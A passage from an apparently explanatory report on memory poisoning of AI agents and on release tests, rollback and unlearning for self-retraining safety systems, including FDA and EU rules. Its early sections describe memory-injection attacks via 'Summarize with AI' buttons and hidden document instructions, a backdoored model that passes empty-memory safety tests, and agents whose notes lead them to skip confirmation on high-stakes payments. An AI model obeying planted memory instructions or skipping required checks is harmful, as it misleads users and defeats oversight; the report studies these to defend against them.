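In Motwani's enforced version, a user's statement outranks notes from any other source and does not expire, so enforcement could even preserve a user's mistake. The simulated user always gave the right answer when asked, so the test could not show what happens when a real user does not.

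Checking the text does not help much either. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added plain false statements to an assistant's memory, such as the wrong number of music playlists. These statements made up 1.2% of the memory but cut the assistant's accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test rejected none of the 360 false statements, because it had no correct facts to compare them with.

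Karunanidhi's false notes came through an untrusted channel, so the software could at least rank them lower. Its default penalty could offset an advantage of up to 0.175 in how closely a note matched the question. The false notes had an advantage of 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions, and the penalty made no measurable difference. A larger penalty raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most of the untrusted notes were harmless, but accuracy fell to 4% when the correct answers came from untrusted sources. With such a penalty, the warehouse agent might never retrieve a visiting driver's true report of a cracked ramp.

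Checking the notes against each other is more likely to catch the supervisor's mistake. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal by the security company Forcepoint to hold any new memory that contradicts an old one until the user confirms it. This would work if an older note described the slippery ramp at bay 3 and the supervisor reread the new entry before confirming it.

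A trusted user can also mislead an agent without making a mistake. In an experiment from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users gave agents minor chores, such as deleting an outdated file, and told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents tended to record this as a general rule, and 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction.

The researchers then gave the agents simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a large payment would go. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The rates were usually lower when the agents had the original conversation instead of a note, but they still ranged from 10% to 60%.

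Missing reports can also distort an agent's notes. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that agents may underestimate a risk when their memories contain only times when risky behaviour turned out well. If drivers never report near misses on a shortcut, the warehouse agent's notes will record only quick, uneventful trips.

### Attempts to poison real assistants

The best evidence from real products concerns advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the user's AI assistant with a prewritten request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Reviewing links in email traffic over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies, some in health and finance.

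All the companies were real businesses, and ready-made tools made the buttons easy to add. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. The effect of the attempts varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

Besides advertising, hidden text in documents could expose a user's private information. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a hypothetical case based on reports by the security researchers Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror. A user opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions, and nothing happens. Days later, an unrelated message triggers the instructions, and the assistant changes its memory so that the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule.

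Microsoft's Copilot assistant screens text for malicious instructions before saving it to memory, checks whether an explicit request to save something matches what the user wanted, and logs changes to the memory. Users can also view and delete what it has saved. Microsoft gives no figures for how well these safeguards work, and Karunanidhi's results suggest that screening for instructions would miss a false statement that contains none.

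### Testing with an empty memory and a full one

Developers often test an agent before it has saved any notes. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning* that a malicious supplier could release a model that passes safety tests with an empty memory but behaves harmfully once its memory has grown. The share of harmful responses rose from below 5% to around 90%.

A test with an empty memory therefore gives little assurance about an agent that has been saving notes for months, and this applies to honest suppliers too. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, developed a way to test agents as their memories grow:

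1. Replay the first few hundred interactions from a long record, so that the agent builds up its notes.
2. Freeze the memory and give the agent a fixed set of 40 test requests.
3. Give the same requests to the same model without any memory.
4. Count a failure only if the answer is unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content comes from the notes.
5. Repeat with a longer stretch of the record.

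Fixed requests are important because the work itself can become riskier. On one Enron employee's email, even an agent without memory accumulated violations as the company neared collapse and the messages became more sensitive.

In two simulated offices with no attacker, most types of memory led to more failures as they grew. Failure rates reached 30% to 50% for systems that searched widely through old notes, but often stayed at 10% to 20% for one that favoured recent notes. Ordinary use would produce much lower rates, because the researchers picked requests that had already caused failures in a trial run. In one example from the Enron emails, the agent used an old postcode from its notes although the current message contained a correction. A warehouse agent could make the same mistake with an old speed limit.

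A manufacturer can run this kind of test before shipping a device, using notes from other sites. Each device will then write its own notes, so someone would have to repeat the test with those. At CURATOR's limit of 107 kilobytes, a technician could copy the notes even over a slow connection and run the test requests on another computer, although the notes might contain workers' names. The requests should include rare dangers such as the icy ramp, because everyday tasks would not show that the device had deleted its only warning about the ramp.

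## Tests that decide whether an updated medical model may go live

Repeating a fixed set of requests can show whether an agent has become less safe, but someone still has to decide how large a decline is acceptable. In the US, a medical device manufacturer can set that limit before the device goes on sale, in a plan for future updates that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with the device. The manufacturer can then release each update that passes the plan's tests without applying again.

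Few AI medical devices resemble a computer that retrains itself on incident reports, but their update plans are relevant here because they set out tests, reviewed by a regulator, that an update must pass before it goes live. A bedside monitor that retrained itself would need such a plan, or else a new application for every significant update.

### What a change control plan contains

Congress authorised these plans in 2022. The current advice on writing one for an AI device is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It recommends three parts:

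- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an impact assessment, which covers their benefits and risks.

An earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), has the same three parts and explains them in detail. The planned changes should be few, specific and testable, and they must keep the device within its intended use. For each change, the protocol states where new data will come from, how retraining works, which test results are good enough and how the update reaches users. The impact assessment covers each change alone and then all of them together.

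One of FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The new version passes if false alarms fall significantly and the detection rate stays within a set margin of the original device's rate. If retraining also enables the monitor to predict instability, the manufacturer has to apply again before advertising this ability, because the plan contains no test for it.

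### Automatic and local updates

The plan must state whether software will install updates automatically or a person will take part in the decision. It must also state whether every device gets the same update (a global change) or devices differ by hospital or patient (a local change). The manufacturer explains which local conditions justify any local changes. Updates can happen once a year or less often, or the device can adapt continuously.

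FDA could in principle authorise a monitor that keeps retraining itself at one hospital. In its 2024 text, the agency says it will consider automatic updates, suggests limiting how far they can go, and advises manufacturers to discuss them with it first. In its more cautious example of a local change, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, validates it against patients' outcomes, and installs it only at the hospitals concerned.

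There seems to be no documented case of an authorised device that retrains and updates itself at a single site. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, but does not discuss whether any of them does this. The headline of Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) is weak evidence that one does. The product is apparently GE HealthCare's, and the article's summary says that developers no longer have to restart the approval process, which would also be true under an ordinary plan where the company tests and sends out every update.

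### When an update fails

If an update misses its targets and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the protocol should require the manufacturer to record the failure and withhold the update. However, the manufacturer may run the test again if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable after a computer crash, but a second attempt gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. If a bad update has a 5% chance of passing each of two independent attempts, its chance of passing at least one is almost 10%.

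Even if an updated model performs well, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan if it departed from the protocol. In another version of the ventilator example, the company has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one planned, so it needs a new application even though the plan covered the change itself. FDA warns that departing from an authorised plan would generally put the device in breach of the law, and that the agency could seize products or seek a court order.

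The guidance is not binding, and it treats several of the dangers in this field as questions for the manufacturer to consider. These include what prevents someone from maliciously adding or deleting data, how staff will know that the alarms still work after an update, and whether there are criteria for rolling back to an earlier version. An authorised plan could therefore have strong protection against poisoning or hardly any, depending on what the manufacturer proposed and the reviewers accepted.

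### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The August 2025 guidance remains the final version. It covers all three main routes to the US market and sets out when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). In a webinar on the 2024 version, officials stressed that plans are optional (FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025). According to Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, plans apply only to changes that would otherwise need a new application.

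Other countries may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale.

Monitoring after sale is the least settled part. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring real-world performance, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told the agency to assess whether it needs new powers to oversee that performance. A change control plan can require monitoring, but its main test takes place before an update goes live.

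### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate the risk of biased feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. It also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

Article 43 resembles the US plan. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

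The EU provisions are binding law, whereas FDA's questions about poisoning are advice. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and neither it nor the US guidance sets a minimum number of test cases. The US guidance advises manufacturers to explain how they will determine the sample size.

As adopted, the Act would apply these requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should check the latest text of the Act for the date that now applies.

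### How many incidents a test needs

Whatever the law requires, a test can detect a worse model only if it includes enough incidents. Suppose a device detects 90% of incidents, and an update that detects only 80% would be unacceptable. The number of true incidents needed to tell the two apart is approximately

*n* = [(*z*<sub>α</sub>√(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + *z*<sub>β</sub>√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))) / (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)]².

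Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.9 and *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.8. The values *z*<sub>α</sub> = 1.645 and *z*<sub>β</sub> = 0.842, from the normal distribution, give a 5% chance of detecting a drop that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is 69 incidents. A site that records ten a year would need seven years to collect them, if all ten are genuine.

An update passes this test unless the data show a fall in its detection rate, so one in five updates with a detection rate of only 80% would get through. A safety gate should probably reject an update unless the data rule out a detection rate as low as 80%. That takes 83 incidents if the two error rates are swapped.

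The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of updates. If a device gets twelve unacceptable updates in a year and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. To bring this down to 5%, each test has to be about twelve times stricter:

| Rule for passing | Incidents per test | Good update rejected | Bad update passes | At least one of twelve bad updates passes |
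|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass unless the data show a fall | 69 | 5% | 20% | 93% |
| Pass only if the data rule out 80% | 83 | 20% | 5% | 46% |
| The same, adjusted for twelve tests | 171 | 20% | 0.4% | 5% |

The last column applies if each test uses new incidents. At ten incidents a year, it would take 17 years to collect enough for a single test under the strictest rule.

A release test that uses only one year's reports is not much better than guessing. Suppose an update passes if it catches at least nine of the ten incidents. An update with a true detection rate of 80% would pass 38% of the time, and one with a rate of 90% would fail 26% of the time.

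False alarms are much easier to measure because the warehouse has 990 shifts recorded as quiet. If the device wrongly warns on 10% of them, the typical random error in that rate is about one percentage point. For a 90% detection rate measured on ten incidents, the error is more than nine points. A gate could therefore reliably detect that an update reduces false alarms, but not that it does so by missing more incidents.

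Global updates can be tested on more incidents than local ones. If 100 hospitals use the same model and each records ten incidents a year, the manufacturer can test an update on 1,000 incidents. If each hospital's device retrains itself, there are 100 different models with only ten incidents each, so the local updates that adapt best to a site are also the hardest to test.

### Small losses that add up

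A model can become much worse over several updates even if the release test is applied correctly each time. Suppose the test allows each update's detection rate to be up to one percentage point lower than the previous version's, perhaps because a small loss seems acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms. After twelve such updates, a detection rate of 90% may have fallen to 78%.

Most sites have too few incidents to enforce that rule. If an update's true detection rate is 90%, showing that it is no worse than 89% takes about 5,900 incidents, at the same statistical error rates as the 83-incident test. A small site has to accept a wider margin, which allows detection to decline faster.

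If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last, the newest may be much worse than the first after several rounds. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in software, where it is more pressing because updates are quick and easy to release.

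One approach treats approval as a long series of hypothesis tests. A model has several scores, such as its sensitivity (the share of people with the condition it catches) and its specificity (the share of people without the condition it correctly clears). An update is acceptable if no score falls by more than a margin ε and at least one score improves.

Suppose ε is 5 points and sensitivity and specificity both start at 80%. The first update lowers sensitivity to 77.5% and raises specificity to 81.25%, which is acceptable. The second raises sensitivity to 78.75% and lowers specificity to 78.75%, which is also acceptable compared with the first update. But both scores are now lower than at the start.

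### Two ways to count bad approvals

Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it, including the original. They define two error rates for a policy to limit.

The first is the bad approval count, the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window, such as the last 15 rounds. The policy controls it with an error budget, which in the simulations was 0.2 for a window of 15 rounds, or roughly 0.013 per test if spread evenly. Each new test uses some of the budget, and that share becomes available again when the test drops out of the window.

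The second is a pair of ratios, which suits a manufacturer that wants improvement on average and can tolerate an occasional setback. Some approved models become benchmarks by proving better than the previous benchmark. The first ratio is

bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks),

and the second has the number of bad benchmarks on top. The policy keeps both low, using the average of the top and the average of the bottom. A manufacturer that proves real improvements gets a larger error budget for later tests. Counting benchmarks prevents a manufacturer from lowering the ratio by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

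Under both policies, the tests compare a candidate with earlier versions, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure. A candidate can be retested as new data arrive until a deadline, and all the tests share one error allowance. This makes waiting for more data safer than simply repeating a failed test.

### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues compared these policies with simpler ones, running each simulation 50 times. In the first, a manufacturer kept proposing updates like the two in the example above, slightly better in one score and worse in the other. In the second, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. In the third, the manufacturer retrained the same type of model on a growing set of data. The table gives sensitivity, at the end of the first two simulations and averaged over the whole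 of the third:

| Approval policy | Declining proposals | Alternating proposals | Growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Limit the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
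| Limit the two ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

When updates were compared only with the last version, performance fell by more than seven points through bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing them only with the original avoided this but worked badly in the second simulation, because an update could be much worse than the best version so far and still beat the original. The two policies with error limits did well in both simulations, but they approved good updates more slowly, which lowered their performance by about two points in the third.

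FDA recommends testing each update against both the original device and the last modified version. If the test is large enough, this should prevent a long decline below the original's performance, but it does not prevent a slow return to that level. If detection improves from 80% to 90%, a series of small losses could bring it back to 80% without failing either comparison. Comparing each update with every approved version, as Feng and colleagues do, prevents this.

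FDA has a similar safeguard for when one company's device is compared with another's. Most AI devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new device has to match the version from before any planned updates. An updated version can serve as the standard only after FDA has cleared it in a later application.

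The simulations had far more data than a single site produces. The first started with 200 new labelled cases per round and added ten more each round, for a total of 239,000 over 200 rounds. The second used 20,000 records, which the warehouse would take 20 years to produce. With so few real incidents, almost no updates would pass under the same policies, and the warehouse's model would in effect be frozen.

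Feng and colleagues warn that if either of their two policies had to limit errors indefinitely, it would approve too few good updates, causing a large loss in average performance. One possible solution they suggest is a thorough expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. For a small site, this review is probably more useful than the exact error limits, because the experts can bring in evidence from elsewhere.

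### When the best model keeps changing

These guarantees depend on the data, or at least the ranking of the models, staying the same. In a last simulation, every proposed update was worse than the current model on average but better at certain times. The policy that limits the bad approval count approved updates at those times and ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the model that was never updated. A device could make the same mistake if, in summer, it approved a model that does well every summer but badly every winter.

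Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, extended the work to drifting data. Instead of choosing one policy in advance, the method runs several in parallel. Some approve quickly and others are very cautious. After each period, it multiplies a policy's weight by

e<sup>−λ × loss</sup>,

where the loss measures how badly the policy's chosen models performed and λ sets how fast the method learns. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose two policies start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 in every period. With λ = 1.6, about the value in the simulations, the better policy has 96% of the weight after ten periods.

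The method can also abstain from making a prediction. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss δ, such as the cost of having a nurse check the patient instead. Feng proved that the average loss stays below δ plus a chosen margin if the data do not change too much from one period to the next. The margin in the simulations was 0.6δ, so the guaranteed limit was 1.6 times the loss from always abstaining. This limit is loose, but the simpler tests have no guaranteed limit when the data drift.

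In four simulations, the version with 12 policies matched or beat the best single policy. It abstained more when new models kept failing and less when the data were stable. On records from more than 40,000 intensive care patients in Boston, a frozen model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. Feng's method kept the average loss at about 0.08. Approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075, because drift was slow and the updates were good. The hospital had randomly shifted the dates to protect patients' privacy, which may have hidden some of the drift.

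In a second test, models predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews, and the drift was clearer. The average error of a frozen model rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Repeated hypothesis tests were the best policy, and Feng's method did almost as well.

Abstaining is useful in a safety device only if someone takes over when the device stops making predictions. If a bedside monitor abstains during an epidemic, the staff have to do its work at their busiest time. The method also needs correct labels for a random sample of current cases in every period, which incident reports do not provide.

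### Why an old test set misses drift

A trusted test set is expensive to build, so a manufacturer has good reason to reuse it, but it represents the site as it was when the data were collected. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe a model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission, using details such as breathing rate and how the patient arrived. COVID-19 changed both. On a test set from before the pandemic, the model's score would have stayed the same while its real performance fell.

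An old test set can also make the gate reject the update that a site needs. Suppose most forklift accidents used to happen on wet floors, but after resurfacing, 80% of them involve blind corners near some new shelving. The test set contains only wet-floor accidents:

| Model | Wet-floor accidents caught | Blind-corner accidents caught | Score on the old test set | True detection rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
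| Current model | 90% | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Updated model | 60% | 90% | 60% | 84% |

The gate would keep the current model, although the updated one catches far more of the accidents that now occur. The old test set is still useful because it shows that the updated model is worse at recognising wet floors, but it can't show whether catching more of the current accidents is worth that loss.

Reusing a test set causes another problem even if nothing at the site changes. Suppose a company tries twelve updates that all have a true detection rate of 85%, tests them on the same 69 incidents and picks the best. If their errors were independent, the winner would score about 92% on average, by luck. Updates of the same model make many of the same errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but the winner's score would still be too high on average. FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will stop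 developers from learning too much about a test set they reuse.

### Why a fresh local test set may be wrong

A test set made from recent local reports reflects current conditions, but it has the same faults as the training data. In the warehouse, the night crew reported 6 of its 16 incidents and the day crew reported all 4 of its own. Suppose one model catches 15 of the night incidents and 1 of the day incidents, while another catches 8 of the night incidents and all 4 of the day incidents. The first model is better, because it catches 16 of the 20 incidents and the second catches 12. But if the night reports are a random sample of the night incidents, the first model will catch about 66% of the *reported* incidents and the second 70%, so the gate would choose the worse model.

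More reports of the same kind would only increase statistical confidence in the wrong release decision. FDA raises a similar problem when it asks whether mistakes in the reference labels tend to coincide with the device's own mistakes. They probably will if both kinds of mistakes come from the same reports.

An attacker benefits in the same way. If the device sets aside every fifth record for testing, about a fifth of the attacker's false day-shift reports will end up in the test set, where a model scores higher for making the mistake the attacker intended. The supplier who blurred a whole round of images also blurred the ones held back for testing. Keeping test records separate from training records prevents a model from memorising the answers, but those answers can still be wrong.

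Correct labels may also arrive too late. Feng and colleagues point out that some outcomes, such as death or a second cancer, take a long time to appear. Treatment can also change the outcome that the test is supposed to check. While it waits for labels, a hospital can monitor the model's inputs, where changes are visible at once, using control charts that raise an alarm when a value leaves its normal range. These charts can show that an old test set no longer resembles current patients, but not whether the model's predictions for them are right.

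A manufacturer could require an update to pass both kinds of test set. The old one would test whether the update still recognises known dangers, with some allowance for dangers that have become rare. The recent one would need labels that someone had checked against a second source, such as camera footage or a full review of patients' notes. The checker should choose cases at random, including ones without a report. At a true incident rate of 2%, finding 83 incidents this way means checking about 4,150 shifts. That is four years of records from one warehouse, or a few weeks of records from 50 similar ones.

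## Retraining systems with data filters, rollback and human review

A release test can stop a bad update, but a retraining system also has to choose its training data and recover when a bad update passes the test. Three published designs handle these tasks differently. *Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) describes a factory inspection system that retrains on images it has labelled itself. *ExLightNet* (Iftikhar, Rafiq and Hassan, 2026) describes a detector of network attacks for homes where people receive care, and a plan for keeping it up to date. Goodman and colleagues designed a US Navy vision system for tracking on the decks of aircraft carriers and assault ships.

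| | Factory inspection | Home-care detector | Navy vision system |
|---|---|---|---|
| When retraining starts | At regular intervals | Every three months, or earlier after drift | When the networks' trust scores fall too low |
| Labels for new data | The model's own | Newly labelled network traffic | The networks' own, where they are confident |
| Test for a new model | A mix of old and recent images | It must beat the current model | It must meet set standards, and a supervisor must approve it unless someone switches approval off |
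| Way back to an old model | None described | Automatic rollback after a failed trial | A reserved set of weights |
| What the researchers tested | The filters and one round of retraining | The detector without any retraining | Retraining on images of rotated digits |

### Filtering labels that the model produced

The factory system checks the printing on wooden popsicle sticks and looks for damaged or upside-down glass bottles. It retrains as follows:

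1. The model labels each photograph "good" or "defective", and the system stores the image, the label and the model's confidence.
2. A confidence filter discards images that the model was unsure about.
3. A drift filter discards images that look too different from the original training images.
4. The system trains the current model briefly on the remaining images and checks the result on a mix of old and recent ones.

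A neural network's confidence is often higher than its accuracy, so the system first divides the model's raw scores by a number *T*. If the scores for "defective" and "good" are 4 and 0, the confidence is 98% with *T* = 1, 88% with *T* = 2 and 73% with *T* = 4. The researchers chose *T* so that confidence matched accuracy on held-out images. They then chose the lowest confidence threshold at which the model met its performance target on those images. The threshold was 79% for sticks and 58% for bottles.

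The drift filter describes each image using 64 numbers from a small network and a histogram of the image's colours. Another model, trained only on original images, checks whether this description resembles those of the originals. The researchers tuned this model on altered copies of the originals so that it would accept mild blurring or brightening and reject severe changes.

They tested the system on 356 stick images and 455 bottle images from periods when the original models had done badly in the factory:

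| | Sticks | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before filtering | 24% | 33% |
| Images kept | 59% | 37% |
| Wrong labels among the images kept | 15% | 15% |
| Correct labels discarded | 34% | 53% |

Abbassi and colleagues report that wrong labels remained on less than 9% of all the production images. Among the images the system trained on, however, about one label in seven was wrong.

They measured the effect with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms:

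| Product and model | Original images | Production images |
|---|---|---|
| Sticks, before retraining | 93.2% | 45.8% |
| Sticks, retrained without filters | 91.7% | 48.8% |
| Sticks, retrained with filters | 88.0% | 59.7% |
| Bottles, before retraining | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| Bottles, retrained without filters | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| Bottles, retrained with filters | 93.8% | 79.1% |

The gain of up to 14% in the paper's summary is the 14-point rise for sticks, which came with a five-point drop on the original images. The bottle model gained only 2.5 points, but filtering prevented a large loss. The production scores cover all the production images, including those the model had just trained on, so the improvement on new products may be smaller.

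The retrained stick model would also have failed the factory's entry test, which required a model to score at least 90% on the original images before a trial in production. Abbassi and colleagues still advise using it, because future sticks will probably resemble recent ones. But a damaged printer part had smudged the recent sticks. Once someone repairs the printer, the old model may work better again, so the factory should keep a copy of it.

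Filtering has a more serious drawback for a safety device. The bottles had developed a new defect, an open mark in the glass, and the filters discarded most of the images that showed it. The model's labels for those images were almost random, so discarding them improved accuracy but prevented the model from learning the new defect. Abbassi and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds would not solve this. If the warehouse device filtered its records in the same way, it might discard the first reports of a new hazard. Sending those reports to a person would be safer.

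### When a new model replaces the old one

In the home-care design, the new model is a "challenger" to the current "champion". The challenger trains on new traffic and a fixed sample of old traffic. It replaces the champion only if it catches a larger share of attacks in a validation test, has a higher F1 score averaged over the types of traffic, and is not too large or slow.

A successful challenger first goes to a small group of gateways, the computers that connect each home's sensors to the internet. Engineers compare it with the champion on the same traffic before sending it to every home. If the challenger does worse, the system automatically restores the champion.

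Iftikhar and colleagues say they have not yet run this process. They measured a fixed detector on 123,117 records from a laboratory network of smart-home devices. It missed 40 of 16,592 attack records and took up 37 kilobytes. Records from the same attack could appear in both the training and test data, which probably made the scores too high.

Their results also point to a problem with choosing whichever model scores higher. The champion scored 0.862 for distinguishing 12 types of traffic, but three training runs with different random starting points averaged 0.835, with a standard deviation of 0.023. If nothing else changed and scores followed a normal curve, a challenger trained in the same way would beat the champion only about one time in eight. A champion whose score was high by chance could therefore block useful updates, while one whose score was low by chance could be replaced by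 a model that is no better. Training several challengers and comparing averages would help.

The trial on a few gateways can quickly reveal false alarms and slow responses. Missed attacks are harder to count because nobody may know they happened. Engineers could stage harmless attacks and count how many go undetected, much as a warehouse could stage a near miss with an empty forklift.

The Navy design replaces models less readily. Even if new weights meet the standards and a supervisor approves them, they replace the reserved set only if the current weights no longer meet the standards, or if the new ones do better and someone has set the system to maximise performance. With that setting off, a model that still meets the standards stays in place even if a slightly better one is available. This gives bad updates fewer chances to get through. In the earlier example, where each bad update had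 a 5% chance of passing, testing two bad updates a year instead of twelve would lower the chance of accepting at least one from 46% to about 10%.

A monitor can also alert users, start retraining or shut the system down. It cannot measure accuracy during use because live images have no labels. Instead, it relies on trust scores, such as how closely an image resembles the training data. These scores correlated with accuracy in the experiments, but a false record that looks ordinary might receive a high score.

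Goodman and colleagues tested the design on small images of handwritten digits that gradually rotated. Retraining helped when they described the change as slow and made little difference when they described it as fast. But they reported rotations of 5 to 20 degrees per step for the slow test and 10 for the fast one, so speed may not explain the difference. They left the design's failure prediction and certification parts for later work.

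### What a rollback has to restore

Saving old weights is not enough to make rollback work. The operator has to save four things together for every version:

- **The weights**, including any running totals that the training method needs, such as the fan detector's table *P*.
- **The thresholds and the rules for preparing the data.** If a supervisor raised the alarm threshold because the poisoned model gave too many warnings, the restored model would stay silent when it should warn. Iftikhar and colleagues would always ship the data preparation settings with the weights for a similar reason.
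- **The replay buffer** as it was when that version finished training.
- **The entry log**, which records each entry's source, date, sensor readings and later corrections, and the version that first trained on it.

These files can be small. If the warehouse used a 37-kilobyte model and a 40-kilobyte buffer of 200 records, a year of weekly versions would take up about 4 megabytes, plus the log. A site computer could easily store that, but most microcontrollers could not and would need to send copies elsewhere.

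If the device restores its earlier weights but keeps the current buffer, it will train on the false entries again at the next update. With 20 new shifts a week, it replays each stored record about a tenth as often as it trains on a new one. After ten weeks, the restored model will have trained on each false entry still in the buffer about as much as the model it replaced did in the week the entry arrived. Emptying the buffer avoids this, but the device may then forget rare dangers. It needs to restore the earlier buffer too, or build a new one from checked entries in the log.

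Ariffin and colleagues' network detector failed after they altered its buffer. They recommend protecting the buffer against tampering and regularly rechecking its labels and readings. These checks also matter for rollback, because a saved buffer may already contain false entries.

Some designs make false data harder to check and remove. *Continual Learning at the Edge* (García-Santaclara, Fernández-Castro and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a cheese factory. Instead of storing old samples, the system trains a second model to generate artificial examples that resemble them. A false sample can influence these examples, but the operator can't find and delete it because it isn't stored. The operator would have to roll back the generator as well as the main model.

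Deleting training data to save storage can also remove evidence that engineers could otherwise use to trace a later fault or rebuild the model. In *Replay-Driven Continual Learning for the Industrial Internet of Things*, Sen, Nielsen and colleagues let an engineer delete incoming data after training and keep only a sample for replay. In their tests on machine tools, replaying part of the old data worked better than replaying all of it, so deletion need not hurt accuracy.

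### How far back to go

Suppose the warehouse device fails to warn about an obviously dangerous wet night in week 40, and nobody knows when the fault began. A technician can run saved versions on that night's readings to find the first one that gives no warning. If the fault persisted once it appeared, testing the middle version and then repeatedly halving the remaining range takes at most six tests for 40 versions.

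If the version from week 23 warns and the one from week 24 does not, the model crossed the alarm threshold in week 24. The first false entry may be much older, because it may have taken several entries to push the model that far. If the log links a suspicious entry in week 24 to an account that first filed a report in week 15, the safest choice would be the version from week 14.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) describes another way to find harmful training records. Given as little as one known wrong output, the method estimates which records contributed to it, then retrains the model without them. In tests on several datasets, this removed several kinds of poison. The method needs the original records, so it cannot replace the log.

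Rolling the model back from week 40 to week 14 discards 26 weeks of learning, or about 520 shifts. At the warehouse's usual rate, those shifts include about five true incident reports. The restored model would also not reflect changes since week 14, such as new shelving, and might be less safe than the faulty model in some places.

The operator can recover most of the loss by checking the entries since week 14 and retraining on the genuine ones. The warehouse would have only about eight incident entries to check. The quiet shifts are harder to check because they may contain unreported incidents, but those mistakes were there before the attack too.

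### Removing bad data without full retraining

Retraining from a clean version is easy with a thousand short records. For a large model it may be too expensive, so researchers have developed methods known as machine unlearning. These adjustments to a trained model are meant to make it behave as if certain records had never been in the training data.

Unlearning can repair honest mistakes quite well. de Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, tested five methods on image classifiers trained with wrong labels. One method gives each known bad record a random label and then trains the model briefly on all the data, which breaks the link between the image and its wrong label. On 310,000 food photographs, about 20% of them mislabelled, the results were:

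| Model | Accuracy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the wrong labels | 71.3% | 703 minutes |
| Retrained without them | 74.2% | 422 minutes |
| Repaired with random labels | 73.1% | 41 minutes |

In a single run on a powerful graphics card, the repair recovered about 60% of the lost accuracy in a tenth of the retraining time. In other tests, removing some of the wrong labels improved the results, and removing more improved them further. The researchers did not test what happens if the list of bad records includes correct ones.

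Deliberate poisoning is harder to undo. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model. They supplied a complete list of the poisoned records and allowed each method up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. No method removed the effects of every type of poison, and methods that worked on images often failed on text.

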